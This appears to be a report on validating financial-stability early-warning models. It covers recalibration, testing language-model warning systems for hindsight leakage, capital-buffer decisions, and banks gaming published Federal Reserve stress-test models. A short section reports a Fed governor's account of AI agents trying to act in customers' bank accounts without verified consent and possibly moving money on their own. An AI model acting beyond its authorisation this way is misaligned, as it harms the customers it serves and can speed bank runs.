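The best evidence on individual banks is Malikkidou and Strohbach's test on the period from July 2022 to September 2023, in which the random forest still ranked the banks well but gave probabilities of distress that were far too high. This error came partly from undersampling in training and partly from a fall in the rate of distress, and the published figures do not separate the two. The ranking remained good while interest rates rose steeply, but the test was mild because higher rates also raised many European banks' profits.

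The market studies add little, because Schmitt does not report whether the first month of stress in 2020 came with a warning, and Aldasoro and colleagues do not score the pandemic separately. The auditors of the Federal Reserve's bank-surveillance models did not publish error rates for that period either.

### Recalibrate, retrain, override or retire

If a model still ranks cases well but its probabilities are too high or too low, recalibration is usually enough. Staff adjust the probabilities, for example by refitting the two numbers in Platt scaling, and leave the rest of the model alone. In the EBA study, adjusting a well-calibrated model from a distress rate of 17.6 percent to one of 3.3 percent would reduce an estimate of 50 percent to about 14 percent. If distress then returned to its earlier rate, the model would understate the risk of every bank. An authority that recalibrates to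 a quiet period should therefore also keep a version calibrated to the long-run distress rate.

Retraining is the remedy when the link between the indicators and financial distress has changed and enough new events have occurred to learn from. It can also make predictions worse. In 2020, GDP collapsed but government support kept companies and banks afloat. A model refitted on that year's data could therefore treat a collapse in GDP as harmless, even though such support may not come next time.

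There is little evidence that frequent retraining helps a simple model. Beutel and colleagues fitted a logit once, on data up to mid-2005, and it predicted the following years about as well as a version they refitted every quarter. The logit predicted worse when they dropped the data from before 1980, although they had suspected that government controls on finance might make the 1970s a poor guide. Old data can also become relevant again after a long time. British inflation exceeded 20 percent in 1975, and a model trained without that decade would have had few precedents for the inflation of 2022.

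A retrained model is a new model and needs its own validation. Staff should run it alongside the old version for several quarters so that the committee can see which changes in its estimates come from the economy and which from the retraining.

Overriding means replacing the model's estimate or signal with a judgement. In the pandemic example, staff could have recalculated the credit ratio with 2019 GDP, giving 157.5 percent instead of 175 percent, and shown the committee both. That is a good override because it has a stated reason, a method others can repeat and an obvious end date. However, officials may override only the warnings they dislike. If all 12 overrides in the log lowered the estimated risk, a validator should ask why, and should score the overrides against outcomes in the same way as the model.

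Retiring a model is right when its indicators have lost their meaning or a simpler model performs as well. Staff who retire a model because of false alarms may do so just before it proves useful. A signal from the first quarter of 2004 would have been confirmed as a false alarm in the first quarter of 2007, two quarters before a crisis began that summer. Keeping a retired model running in the background takes little effort and preserves the record.

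### Deposit runs by AI agents

Some changes have no past data. In *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a speech in Milan on 16 November, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr (2026) warned that AI agents acting for customers could speed up withdrawals from banks under stress. An agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of weakness and move the money without waiting for the customer. Charles (2026), in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*, quotes him on the possibility of "runs that unfold in minutes".

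Barr said that major banks, which he did not name, had found agents trying to act in retail accounts when the banks could not verify the customer's consent, but he gave no evidence about runs. *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (Reuters, 2026) reports that 87 percent of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's latest financial stability report called AI a salient risk. The worries it lists from that survey are cyberattacks, complex financing of AI and a fall in share prices, not withdrawals. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make such runs unlikely any time soon.

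Retraining cannot prepare a model for this, because there are no cases to learn from. The checks above may not help either. An agent-driven run could hit a bank whose capital, liquidity and earnings are all well within the training range, and quarterly accounts would not reflect the run until it was over.

The model may still identify weak banks a year ahead, since unrealised losses and uninsured deposits make a bank vulnerable however fast depositors withdraw. But the assumption that supervisors have time to respond once a run starts would no longer hold. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports the same concern from Barr's speech, that banks and regulators would have less time to act. If withdrawals reached 1 percent of deposits a minute, a bank that can pay out 30 percent would run out of money in half an hour.

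Supervisors can test that assumption by setting a withdrawal speed and calculating which banks would run out of cash before help could arrive. They could also start collecting data on daily deposit flows and on how many customers have authorised an agent to move their money. Until such data exist, the documentation should list agent-driven runs among the events the model does not cover, and supervisors should record any allowance for them in the override log as a judgement.

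## How can a warning system that uses a language model be tested?

Some central banks are experimenting with warning systems that include a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce a plausible reply to a written request, or prompt. Such a model can sort through a thousand news reports in minutes, but it is hard to test on past crises because its training text usually describes them. A language model released in 2025 has processed many accounts of the 2008 crisis, so it may "predict" that crisis from the news of 2006 only because its training text included the outcome. This problem does not arise with a logit fitted to data up to 2006, because those data contain nothing about 2008. A fair test of a language model has to use events later than its training text, and there are few such events. American supervisors also have no ready-made standard to use, since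 the 2026 US guidance does not cover generative AI.

### A neural network paired with a language model

*Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets* (Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype developed at the BIS that forecasts strain in the currency market. Buying yen with euros should cost the same as buying dollars with euros and then yen with the dollars. If a euro costs 1.10 dollars and a dollar costs 150 yen, a euro should cost 165 yen. Traders normally close any gap between the two prices within seconds, so persistent gaps suggest the market is not working properly. The researchers measure the gap every minute, take its standard deviation over each day, and average the result over 20 days.

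The researchers forecast this average with a recurrent neural network, which reads the data day by day and carries forward a summary of earlier days. It has more than 100 daily inputs, including exchange rates, bond yields, trading costs and measures of volatility. Each forecast covers a 20-day period that starts 60 business days (about three months) later. They trained the network on data up to the end of 2020 and tested it on the following three and a half years.

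A second network inside the first gives each indicator a weight, which can change daily. The weights add up to one, and the system multiplies each indicator by its weight divided by the day's largest weight. If the largest weight is 0.10, an indicator with a weight of 0.05 is halved before it enters the forecast. Staff can read the weights directly, without computing Shapley values. But the weights sometimes changed a lot while the forecast stayed the same, and some of the changes matched no known stress event, so a jump in one weight is not a warning by itself.

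When the forecast rises, staff give the language model the names of the heavily weighted indicators and a collection of recent news. In their main example, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the names of four unusual signals, all from currency markets, and about 1,000 news items from the first half of July 2023. They asked it for the three developments that a supervisor should monitor. According to a Systemic Risk Centre summary (2026), the reply covered diverging views on Federal Reserve policy, a fall in the dollar to a 15-month low, and sharp rises in currencies such as the Mexican peso. The researchers link the first item to the sell-off in US government bonds in October 2023. One of them, Gelos (2025), said in the speech *Using machine learning to monitor financial markets* that staff still searched for news by hand.

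### What the BIS results show

The network's errors in the test period were significantly larger than those of a simple autoregressive model, which mostly carries today's value forward. This was also true on ten dates of market stress, including the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Aquilina and colleagues call the difference in errors small, but it equals 39 percent of the standard deviation of the price gap in that period.

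The network was better at anticipating the direction of change. Its forecasts explained 53 percent of the variation in later price gaps and remained informative when the researchers added the simple model's forecasts to the same regression. On average, a 1-unit rise in the forecast went with a rise of only 0.47 in the outcome. The researchers conclude that the network is a useful guide to the movement of the gap but not to its size.

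They also argue that, because the forecasts are smooth, a forecast of trouble is very likely to come true. That does not follow, since a smooth forecast can also be wrong for months at a time. Their formal tests set no warning threshold, so they don't produce the false-alarm rate a supervisor would need.

The researchers acknowledge that the network did not forecast the market stress at the start of the pandemic, which began outside the financial system, and that it covers only one currency pair. They consider language models suitable for giving people additional material to evaluate, not for making forecasts on their own.

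The July 2023 example has a more basic problem. Aquilina and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro because, they write, its training data ended in early 2023, before the October sell-off. But Google Cloud's documentation page, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, lists the cutoff as January 2025. The training text could therefore have included news about the sell-off, and even the September 2024 Federal Reserve study of it that the researchers cite. The example shows that the model can write a relevant summary of old news, but not that anyone could have obtained the same summary in July 2023.

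The prompt also required exactly three developments, so the model would have listed three in a quiet month too. A validator could run the same prompt on news from quiet months and with randomly chosen indicators, then ask experts to rate the lists without telling them which inputs produced each list.

In a second example, the researchers gave a language model 200 to 300 articles a day from the two business days before the market turmoil of 5 August 2024. The model identified the Bank of Japan's tighter policy and the danger that investors who had borrowed cheaply in yen would rush to repay. That was a main cause of the turmoil. However, the prompt named no indicators, so this result is not evidence that the network's weights improve the search.

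### How much of a good backtest is memory?

Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, found that Google's PaLM model predicted US inflation in 2019–23 more accurately than a survey of professional forecasters in most years. But these forecasts were in-sample, meaning that the model's training data could already cover the years it was predicting.

In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on questions whose answers were not yet known. Every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, they asked it to estimate US inflation for the current month and the next 12. They then asked the same question with pretended dates going back to 2019, telling the model to ignore anything after the pretended date. The table compares the model's estimates for the current month with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland.

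| Period | Squared error, as a multiple of the Cleveland Fed's | Wrong direction, GPT-4 Turbo | Wrong direction, Cleveland Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 – April 2023, pretended dates before the training cutoff | 2.2 | 24% | 18% |
| May 2023 – April 2024, pretended dates after the cutoff | 12.8 | 67% | 8% |
| May 2024 – June 2025, live | 7.3 | 54% | 15% |

Lost memory could explain the decline, but so could the model's lack of internet access, which left it in 2024 without recent figures that the Cleveland Fed had. The forecasts dated May 2021 for inflation a year later give more direct evidence of leakage. Inflation had not exceeded 5 percent in the previous ten years, yet 17.5 percent of the replies gave a forecast of 8.6 percent, close to the actual figure of 8.53 percent.

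Telling a language model to ignore information after a given date does not reliably stop it from using that information. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o whether US growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5 percent, and told it to use nothing from after 2010. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0 percent afterwards. For quarters after its actual training cutoff of October 2023, it was right only 40 percent of the time, though that is probably just two quarters out of five.

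Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that a poor backtest is as uninformative as a good one. A model that gives a wrong forecast for 2008 may lack skill, or it may be reproducing mistaken forecasts published at the time.

One test can help a validator detect whether a language model's forecasts draw on its knowledge of later events. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) give a model the same economic figures and the same instruction to ignore later events, but change the date of the forecast. One version gives today's date as 15 May 2005, and the other gives a date well after the model's release. Because the figures are the same, the forecasts should be too. None of the models they tested passed.

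Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, remove the figures and the news altogether. They give the model only a company's name and a date, and ask whether its share price rose or fell that day. The model must reply "up", "down" or "unknown", and the score is

recall = P(up) + P(down)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each reply. For the photography company Kodak on 29 July 2020, when its shares soared after news of a government loan, P(up) was about 0.9999. Recall fell almost to zero after the model's December 2023 cutoff.

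The researchers then checked whether recall had improved the model's forecasts from news headlines. When the model rated a headline one step more positive, the next-day return tended to be 0.21 percentage points higher. This link was about a third stronger where recall was one standard deviation above average, but the difference disappeared in 2024. Supervisors could ask the model a similar question about each month in a backtest, without giving it any news. For example, they could ask whether the Treasury market came under stress in October 2023. If the model gives a definite, correct answer, that month should not count.

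### Remedies and their weaknesses

Testing only on events after the training cutoff works if the cutoff date is correct, but that date is not always easy to establish. Alam and colleagues found that OpenAI had given two cutoff dates for GPT-4 Turbo, April and December 2023. Eliseev and Seleznev use the model's release date instead, which is safer.

The larger problem is the small number of events. Aquilina and colleagues list ten stress dates in their test period, or about three a year, so two years of testing would supply about six. A system that tossed a coin before each one would have an 11 percent chance of catching at least five. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn against using such small samples to confirm a backtest, because the comparison is unlikely to detect a model's reliance on memory.

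A supervisor can gather evidence faster by scoring forecasts of frequently published data. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search estimate 16 US economic indicators every hour until the official release. Over six months, the best model, GPT-5, tied with the consensus of professional economists on the study's main score. Alam and colleagues got much worse results from an older model without web access, so that failure should not count against newer systems. However, estimating last month's retail sales is far easier than warning of a crisis.

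The same study shows why web search can ruin a backtest. When the models continued estimating for five days after a release, their estimates jumped to the published figure. A validator should therefore switch off web search in a backtest and supply only saved documents with known publication times.

Another remedy is to hide names and dates so that the model cannot identify the episode. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed the names, numbers, places and dates from company earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Financial-stability news would be at least as hard to disguise, because a description such as "the largest American bank failure since 2008" reveals the date. Heavier masking can remove information that the forecast needs. Even if the model fails to name the episode, its reply may still draw on memory.

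Researchers can also train models only on text up to a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this and reports that, in a financial forecasting test, the set-up with hindsight earned 0.264 percentage points more per standard deviation than the one without. However, Eliseev and Seleznev note that such models are usually several orders of magnitude smaller than leading models, so an authority can learn little from their test results about the system it would actually use.

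A supervisor can also narrow the task. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, extracting names, dates and reported numbers is usually safe, because the correct answer does not depend on what happened later. Picking out "risks" or "important" developments is not safe, and the BIS prompt required that kind of judgement.

### Answers that change

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how often it chooses a less likely next word. Google Cloud lists the default for Gemini 2.5 Pro as 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 2. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation, but Eliseev and Seleznev point out that current software often does not guarantee identical replies even then.

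Staff should run each prompt many times and report how often each risk appears. A single run will probably miss a risk that appears in 30 percent of replies, but five independent runs have an 83 percent chance of including it at least once.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect the model's output. Alam and colleagues had included "Jan2024: 3.2%" in their prompt to show the format they wanted, and could not rule out that the model had treated the figure as information. They used an older example in the back-dated prompts and found that the choice made little difference. A validator can check how much wording matters by preparing, say, ten equivalent versions of a prompt before the test and counting how many lead to the same warning.

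The supplier can change the model as well. According to Google's 2025 model card *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, the company renamed "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and gave the old name to a newer version. A log that recorded only "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" could refer to either version. Some suppliers offer dated versions that do not change, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that Lopez-Lira and colleagues used. An authority can go further by downloading a model with openly available weights and keeping its own copy.

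Each new version of a language model needs its own validation, just as a retrained model does, and this is hard to keep up because new versions appear so often. Eliseev and Seleznev observe that models more than two months old are rare in the top ten of a popular public ranking, so newer models may have overtaken a model by the end of a six-month live test. An authority will often have to choose between a newer model and one that has been tested.

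### Convincing explanations that may be false

In one of Eliseev and Seleznev's examples, the model Kimi-K2 had to forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate for May 2006 using only the figures supplied and knowledge from before mid-2002. It cited the rate rises of 1994 and 1999, reasoned that the Federal Reserve would raise rates by a quarter of a point at each meeting, and forecast 5.0 percent, which was the actual rate. The reasoning is sensible, but a reader cannot tell whether it produced the number or only justified one the model had already seen.

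A language model's citations are not reliable evidence either. Alam and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to list its sources. The lists looked reasonable, but the researchers found no significant correlation between the sources the model cited and its forecasts.

In the BIS prototype, the language model receives only news articles and the names of the indicators. It has no access to the neural network's calculations, so its reply offers a story that fits the indicators but cannot explain why the network forecast stress. Staff should trace each factual statement to a supplied article and treat the link between the article and the forecast as a hypothesis to investigate.

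### What to record

Exact reproduction may be impossible, but another analyst should be able to repeat the procedure and get a similar spread of replies. Besides the usual model documentation, staff should save for each warning:

- The exact version of the language model, its supplier, its stated cutoff, and the date and time of each query.
- The temperature and other settings, and whether web search was on.
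- The full prompt, including any examples of the desired format.
- Every document supplied, in its original order and with its publication time.
- All the replies, including those that staff discarded.
- The neural network's inputs, forecast and weights for that day.
- Any changes that staff made before the text reached the committee.

The saved replies matter most if the supplier later withdraws the model, because they are then the only evidence of what the committee's staff saw.

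### Central banks' own projects

Judging by what it has published, the European Central Bank has moved furthest towards regular use. *From dictionaries to AI* (Fell, Gardó and colleagues, 2026), a feature in the bank's May 2026 *Financial Stability Review*, compared three ways of measuring how worried the *Review* had sounded over two decades. One counted words from a fixed list, another used FinBERT, a smaller language model adapted to financial text, and the third used prompts to a GPT model. The three measures broadly moved together, which is reassuring because counting words from a fixed list does not rely on any memory of later events. The GPT method was better at isolating sentences that contained an explicit assessment of risk. Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks* (2026) reports that it also gave stronger signals during the 2008 crisis and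 the pandemic. A model's memory could help it most in those periods.

In *A SPOT in the dark*, Kellner, Lang and colleagues (2026) present a more ambitious ECB project, the SPOT indicator. Existing indicators measure weaknesses such as high debt, but not the events that might turn a weakness into a crisis, such as a war or a bank failure. SPOT uses language models to extract the severity and probability of such events from financial news published since 2005. Kellner and colleagues report that it rose ahead of major past events and improved estimates of how badly the economy might do.

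The articles were written before those events, but the models that read them were trained later. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing, which a model trained only on earlier text might class as optimistic and a later model as negative. The same effect could push up SPOT's readings for 2007. Its readings for months after each model's training cutoff are therefore better evidence, but there are few of them so far.

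Fell and colleagues describe such tools as a complement to expert judgement and stress tests, not a replacement. Staff at the Federal Reserve and the Bank of Russia have been studying how the models fail. In the Federal Reserve Board paper *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found that language models mix the first published version of a statistic with later revisions. On any given date, a model is also likely to treat some figures as available before their release. An analyst who asks a model what officials knew in September 2008 may therefore get figures that nobody had at the time.

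## How far can a macroprudential decision rest on a model's warning?

A warning can justify a cautious, reversible step, such as a first increase in the countercyclical capital buffer. Much stronger action requires other evidence. Model A, the earlier scoring example, caught 80 percent of pre-crisis quarters and raised false alarms in 18 percent of calm ones. A signal from it multiplies the odds of a crisis by 80/18, or about 4.4, and the absence of a signal multiplies them by 20/82, or about 0.24. The resulting odds depend heavily on the committee's estimate before it saw the model's output.

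| Committee's estimate before seeing the model | After a signal | After no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 33% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 66% | 9.5% |

The calculation is valid only if the committee's own estimate rests on different information from the model's. If the members started at 30 percent because they had seen the credit figures, and the model issued its warning because of the same figures, they are counting the evidence twice.

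### From a credit gap to a capital requirement

For the buffer, officials start from a formula that the Basel Committee published in 2010. When the credit-to-GDP gap is below 2 percentage points, the guide is zero. When it is above 10 points, the guide is 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. In between, it is

guide = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

If credit is 150 percent of GDP and its trend is 144 percent, the gap is 6 points and the guide is 1.25 percent. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another €1.25 billion of capital, which it could raise by keeping profits or issuing shares.

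The committee may depart from the guide and sometimes should. As in the pandemic, a collapse in GDP can widen the gap with little new lending, and the formula could then produce the full 2.5 percent just when banks need to use their capital. After a boom, the guide is too low because the trend stays high for years. If credit has fallen to 150 percent of GDP while the trend is still 170, the ratio would have to rise by 22 points, with the trend unchanged, before the guide rose above zero.

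An early-warning system adds a probability to the buffer decision, but no agreed formula converts that probability into a buffer rate. A committee given an estimate of 33 percent still has to decide whether it calls for half a percentage point or two percentage points. Most committees settle this by discussion, so two committees with the same estimate from the same model can set different buffers.

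### Whether the warning comes early enough

Bluwstein and colleagues train their models to recognise the two years before a crisis, which they describe as enough time to activate the buffer. With annual data, those two years can produce two warnings, but only the first could help, and only if the committee acted on it at once. Suppose a crisis begins in late 2027. The 2025 figures are complete by spring 2026, the committee decides in June 2026, and banks must comply by June 2027, just in time. The 2026 figures arrive in spring 2027, and a buffer announced that June would take effect in June 2028, after the crisis had started.

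Quarterly data shorten the delay, but committees also tend to wait for a signal to persist before they act. Each quarter they wait leaves banks one quarter less to build capital.

A crisis can arrive before an announced buffer increase takes effect, as happened in Britain. In December 2019 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee announced that the countercyclical capital buffer would rise from 1 to 2 percent a year later. The committee wanted a higher buffer in ordinary times and was not responding to a crisis warning. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, it cut the buffer to zero, so banks had one percentage point of capital to draw on instead of two.

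A late warning still has some value, since supervisors can send inspectors to the most exposed banks, ask those banks to hold back dividends, and check that they could borrow quickly from the central bank. These steps don't need 12 months' notice, but each adds less capital than a buffer that banks have already built.

### What the two errors cost

The Basel Committee's 2010 study of stronger capital rules is still a common reference for the costs. Its central estimate was that each extra percentage point of required capital lowers output by about 0.09 percent in the long run. In the research it reviewed, the typical crisis had a cumulative cost of about 63 percent of one year's GDP. The figure was about 19 percent if output eventually recovered in full, and about 158 percent if much of the loss was permanent.

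By a rough calculation from these numbers, a full 2.5-point buffer held for three years would cost 2.5 × 0.09 × 3, or about 0.7 percent of a year's GDP. If one warning in three is right, the authority builds three buffers for each one that precedes a crisis, at a total cost of about 2 percent of GDP. The policy breaks even if the buffer removes about 3 percent of the cost of a typical crisis, 11 percent of a mild one, or just over 1 percent of a severe one.

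On these figures, a committee should tolerate many false alarms. But the 0.09 percent estimate describes a permanent requirement that banks have had years to meet. A buffer that rises within 12 months, perhaps when profits are low, could cut lending by more. If the true cost were five times as high, the buffer would have to remove about 16 percent of a typical crisis's cost. Nobody has measured well how much of that cost a buffer removes, because few countries had built up a sizeable one before a banking crisis.

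The calculation also leaves out who is affected by each outcome. A false alarm immediately hurts borrowers and bank shareholders, who can complain, while people whose jobs are saved when a crisis is averted never find out. A committee left to its discretion will therefore tend to act too late, whatever weight μ it has formally placed on missed crises. This is the main argument for giving a model some formal role.

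### When policy makes a warning look false

If policymakers act on a correct warning and prevent the crisis, the warning looks like a false alarm. This lowers the model's score and distorts the next version, which is trained on the same data.

Suppose that 40 percent of the situations a model flags would end in a crisis if nobody intervened, and that a buffer prevents half of these crises. The observed rate is then 20 percent. Staff retrain the model on those outcomes, and its estimate for such situations falls to 20 percent. If the committee's threshold is 25 percent, the signals stop, the buffers lapse, and the crisis rate returns to 40 percent, even though the model's estimates matched its training data at every stage.

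If p is the risk of a crisis without intervention and e is the share of crises that policy prevents, the observed crisis rate is p × (1 − e). Staff can correct the observed rate by solving for p, but they have to assume a value for e, which is the hardest quantity to estimate. With an observed rate of 20 percent, p is 25 percent if policy prevents a fifth of crises and 50 percent if it prevents three fifths.

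Staff can also limit the problem by leaving out of the training data the quarters in which the authority acted on a signal, although they then lose some of the most informative cases. They can record each buffer decision beside the indicators, so that a later model can separate the effect of the boom from the effect of the policy. They can also pool data from countries with similar booms, only some of which raised their buffers. However, the countries that acted may have faced greater risks, so a simple comparison could understate the policy's effect.

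The distortion is probably small for now, because the main comparisons of crisis models use no data after 2017, and few countries had raised the countercyclical capital buffer by then. It will grow as modellers add later data. If a committee keeps no log of its decisions today, its successors will be unable to correct for the effects of those decisions.

### When banks know the model

A bank whose capital requirement depends on a model has a reason to study that model. The fullest public dispute about this concerns the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which use 21 component models to determine each large bank's stress capital buffer. The buffer equals the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus four quarters of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's ratio is projected to fall from 12 to 9 percent and its planned dividends equal 0.6 percent of risk-weighted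 assets, its buffer is 3.6 percent.

Since 2019, the Federal Reserve had published the general structure of its supervisory stress test models and some average loss rates. Its proposal of 18 November 2025, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models*, came with complete documentation, including the equations and coefficients, the known limitations and the alternatives that staff had considered. Under the proposal, the Board would also invite comments each year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models, and it would answer substantive comments before using a changed model.

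The Federal Reserve expected four benefits from the proposal. Public scrutiny should make the tests fairer and more credible. Academics and analysts could suggest improvements. Banks could plan their capital with fewer surprises, which might make them more willing to lend, and investors could better judge each bank's risks. Governor Christopher Waller supported the proposal on similar grounds in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). Michelle Bowman, the Board's vice chair for supervision, complained of "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" in the old tests and the lack of a meaningful appeals process, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025).

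The proposal also listed the drawbacks. Public comment would slow changes to the models, so the tests might miss new risks. The Federal Reserve cited research on one outdated model, the stress test that the regulator of the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used before 2008. Banks might stop investing in their own risk models and rely on the Federal Reserve's, which is known as "model monoculture". They could also move into assets whose risks the published models understate.

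Suppose, for example, that the model correctly projects recession losses of 6 percent on office loans but projects 5 percent on warehouse loans, when the true figure would be 8 percent. A bank that moves $10 billion from offices to warehouses cuts its projected losses from $600 million to $500 million, which lowers its capital requirement, while its true losses in a recession rise from $600 million to $800 million. If every large bank does the same, they all hold the same underestimated risk.

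In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) explains his vote against the package. He expected banks to object to whatever raised their requirements and stay silent about errors in their favour, so that comments would only push capital down. He also noted that the Federal Reserve could not take back published models and had not tried to estimate how far banks' gaming of the tests would lower capital. Changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital ratios by about 1 percentage point, or $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 tests. According to the proposal, a revised income model would largely offset this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last because that model would use the industry's own estimates. Senator Elizabeth Warren made the same objection about gaming, according to Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve requests comment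 on proposal to enhance the transparency*.

The proposal included two safeguards against temporary adjustments by banks. The tested balance sheets would be dated 30 September instead of 31 December, so banks could not change their holdings after reading that year's published material, though the balance sheets would be a quarter older. For banks with large trading businesses, the Federal Reserve would choose the date of the market shock from a full year instead of five months, which would make it harder for a bank to look safe only on that date. Neither safeguard would stop a bank from holding more warehouse loans all year.

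The delays began before the rule was final. In February 2026 the Board voted to keep existing stress capital buffers until 2027 while it considered public feedback (Bloomberg Government, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026). Barr dissented, arguing that the buffers should reflect the banks' latest risks (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026).

The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the changes on 30 September by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr again the only dissenter. The Board will average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026), starting in 2028 (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, Wallstreetcn). The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly volatility of the requirements without materially changing their overall level.

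Averaging makes planning easier for banks but delays the response to new risks. If a bank's calculated buffer jumps from 3 to 5 percent because its loans have become riskier, its requirement rises only to 4 percent in the first year.

Nobody can yet tell whether the published models have led to gaming. Validators could check whether the loan portfolios that have grown fastest since October 2025 are those on which the Federal Reserve's models project lower losses than the banks' own models do. A strong pattern of this kind would support Barr. Validators would have to start soon, because banks may gradually bring their own models into line with the Federal Reserve's, and the comparison would then no longer help detect gaming.

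Gaming is a weaker objection to publishing a country-level crisis model than to publishing a model of individual banks. No single bank can move national credit, house prices or the yield curve enough to change the country-level estimate, so an authority gains little by keeping that model secret and loses outside criticism. A bank-level model relies on figures that each bank reports about itself. For that kind of model, an authority could publish its general method and error rates and keep the exact weights and cutoffs confidential.

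The financial system as a whole can still adapt to a country-level model. A buffer triggered by bank credit may push lending towards non-banks, as Alessi and Detken expected tighter bank rules to do generally. Staff should therefore monitor total credit as well as the indicator that triggers the buffer.

### Crises with no precedent

Bluwstein and colleagues accept that some events, such as the economic fallout from Covid-19, are almost certainly unknowable in advance. In a 2022 article on artificial intelligence and systemic risk, Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann argued more broadly that AI could help the authorities in many ways but could also destabilise the financial system. One reason was "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody has thought to look for and that therefore do not appear in the data. They also warned that people could use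 similar technology to find and exploit weaknesses in the system, and that many institutions relying on AI could amplify booms and busts.

The objection from unknown unknowns is strongest for crises that start in a new part of the financial system. A model trained on property booms has no basis for detecting a hidden build-up of risk in an unfamiliar kind of contract. More data on property booms would not help, and a more flexible algorithm might do worse by fitting the old pattern more closely.

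The usual reply is that a buffer can work even if nobody knows what will set off a crisis. Bluwstein and colleagues say their indicators show how vulnerable a country is to shocks and are not necessarily what triggers a crisis. Capital that banks built up because credit was growing too fast can absorb losses from a pandemic as well as from a property crash. On this view, a model that cannot predict the shock is still useful if it identifies the countries a shock would hurt most.

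That reply supports acting on a warning, but not relying on the absence of one. If the next crisis comes from a source the model does not cover, the estimate will stay low until the losses appear. Earlier work by Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer, using up to 211 years of stock-market data, found that long periods of low volatility tended to precede banking crises, which is a reason for particular caution in quiet times. Officials should not use a low estimate to justify letting banks hold less capital. Nor should they read the 2.6 percent in the table above as the chance of any crisis, because it covers only crises like those in the data.

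### Deferring to the model, or ignoring it

Danielsson and his co-authors also named the need for trust as a danger. Officials may come to trust a system on routine tasks, where it makes thousands of forecasts and staff soon see the results, and then extend that trust to rare decisions on which it has no record. Ranking individual banks well every quarter is little evidence that a model can foresee a national crisis.

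People can also trust a model too little. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. An early-warning system will make many visible mistakes. If one warning in three is right, and the warnings are independent, there is a 20 percent chance that the first four will all be false. Few committees would then take the fifth warning seriously, even though the model would be performing as its validators expected.

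Telling committee members the model's expected error rate before its first signal should help. They can also write down their own estimates before they see the model's, so that staff can see whether the model changed anyone's mind and, after some years, compare the members' forecasts with the model's. If every estimate moves to within a point or two of the model's figure, the committee is no longer an independent check on the model, while if no estimate ever moves, the authority is not using the model.

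A committee also needs to know how much its members' estimates rely on the same data as the model. Market contacts, examiners' reports and discussions with lenders provide additional evidence, but a staff paper based on the same credit ratio as the model does not, even if its conclusion closely matches the model's.

### Silicon Valley Bank: detection or action?

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 mainly because its managers handled its risks badly, according to the Federal Reserve's review that April. Barr, who led the review, also criticised the supervisors for not fully understanding how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and for not making sure that it fixed the problems they found quickly enough. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

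Supervision of the bank's interest-rate risk shows both failings. Examiners noted weaknesses in how the bank managed this risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding on it until November 2022. They were preparing to downgrade its rating for this risk when the bank failed, a year after the Federal Reserve began raising rates.

The bank also failed to act on its own models' results. It had exceeded its internal limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2022 it changed its assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits with it, which reduced the measured risk without changing the balance sheet. An authority can similarly remove an unwelcome warning by changing an indicator or a threshold. People who want a warning to go away should therefore not be able to approve changes to the model.

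The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General reached a compatible conclusion in a September 2023 review, finding that supervision had not evolved as the bank grew larger and more complex. According to PwC's *Our Take* (2025), Bowman said in September 2025 that the Federal Reserve was conducting a further review of the failure.

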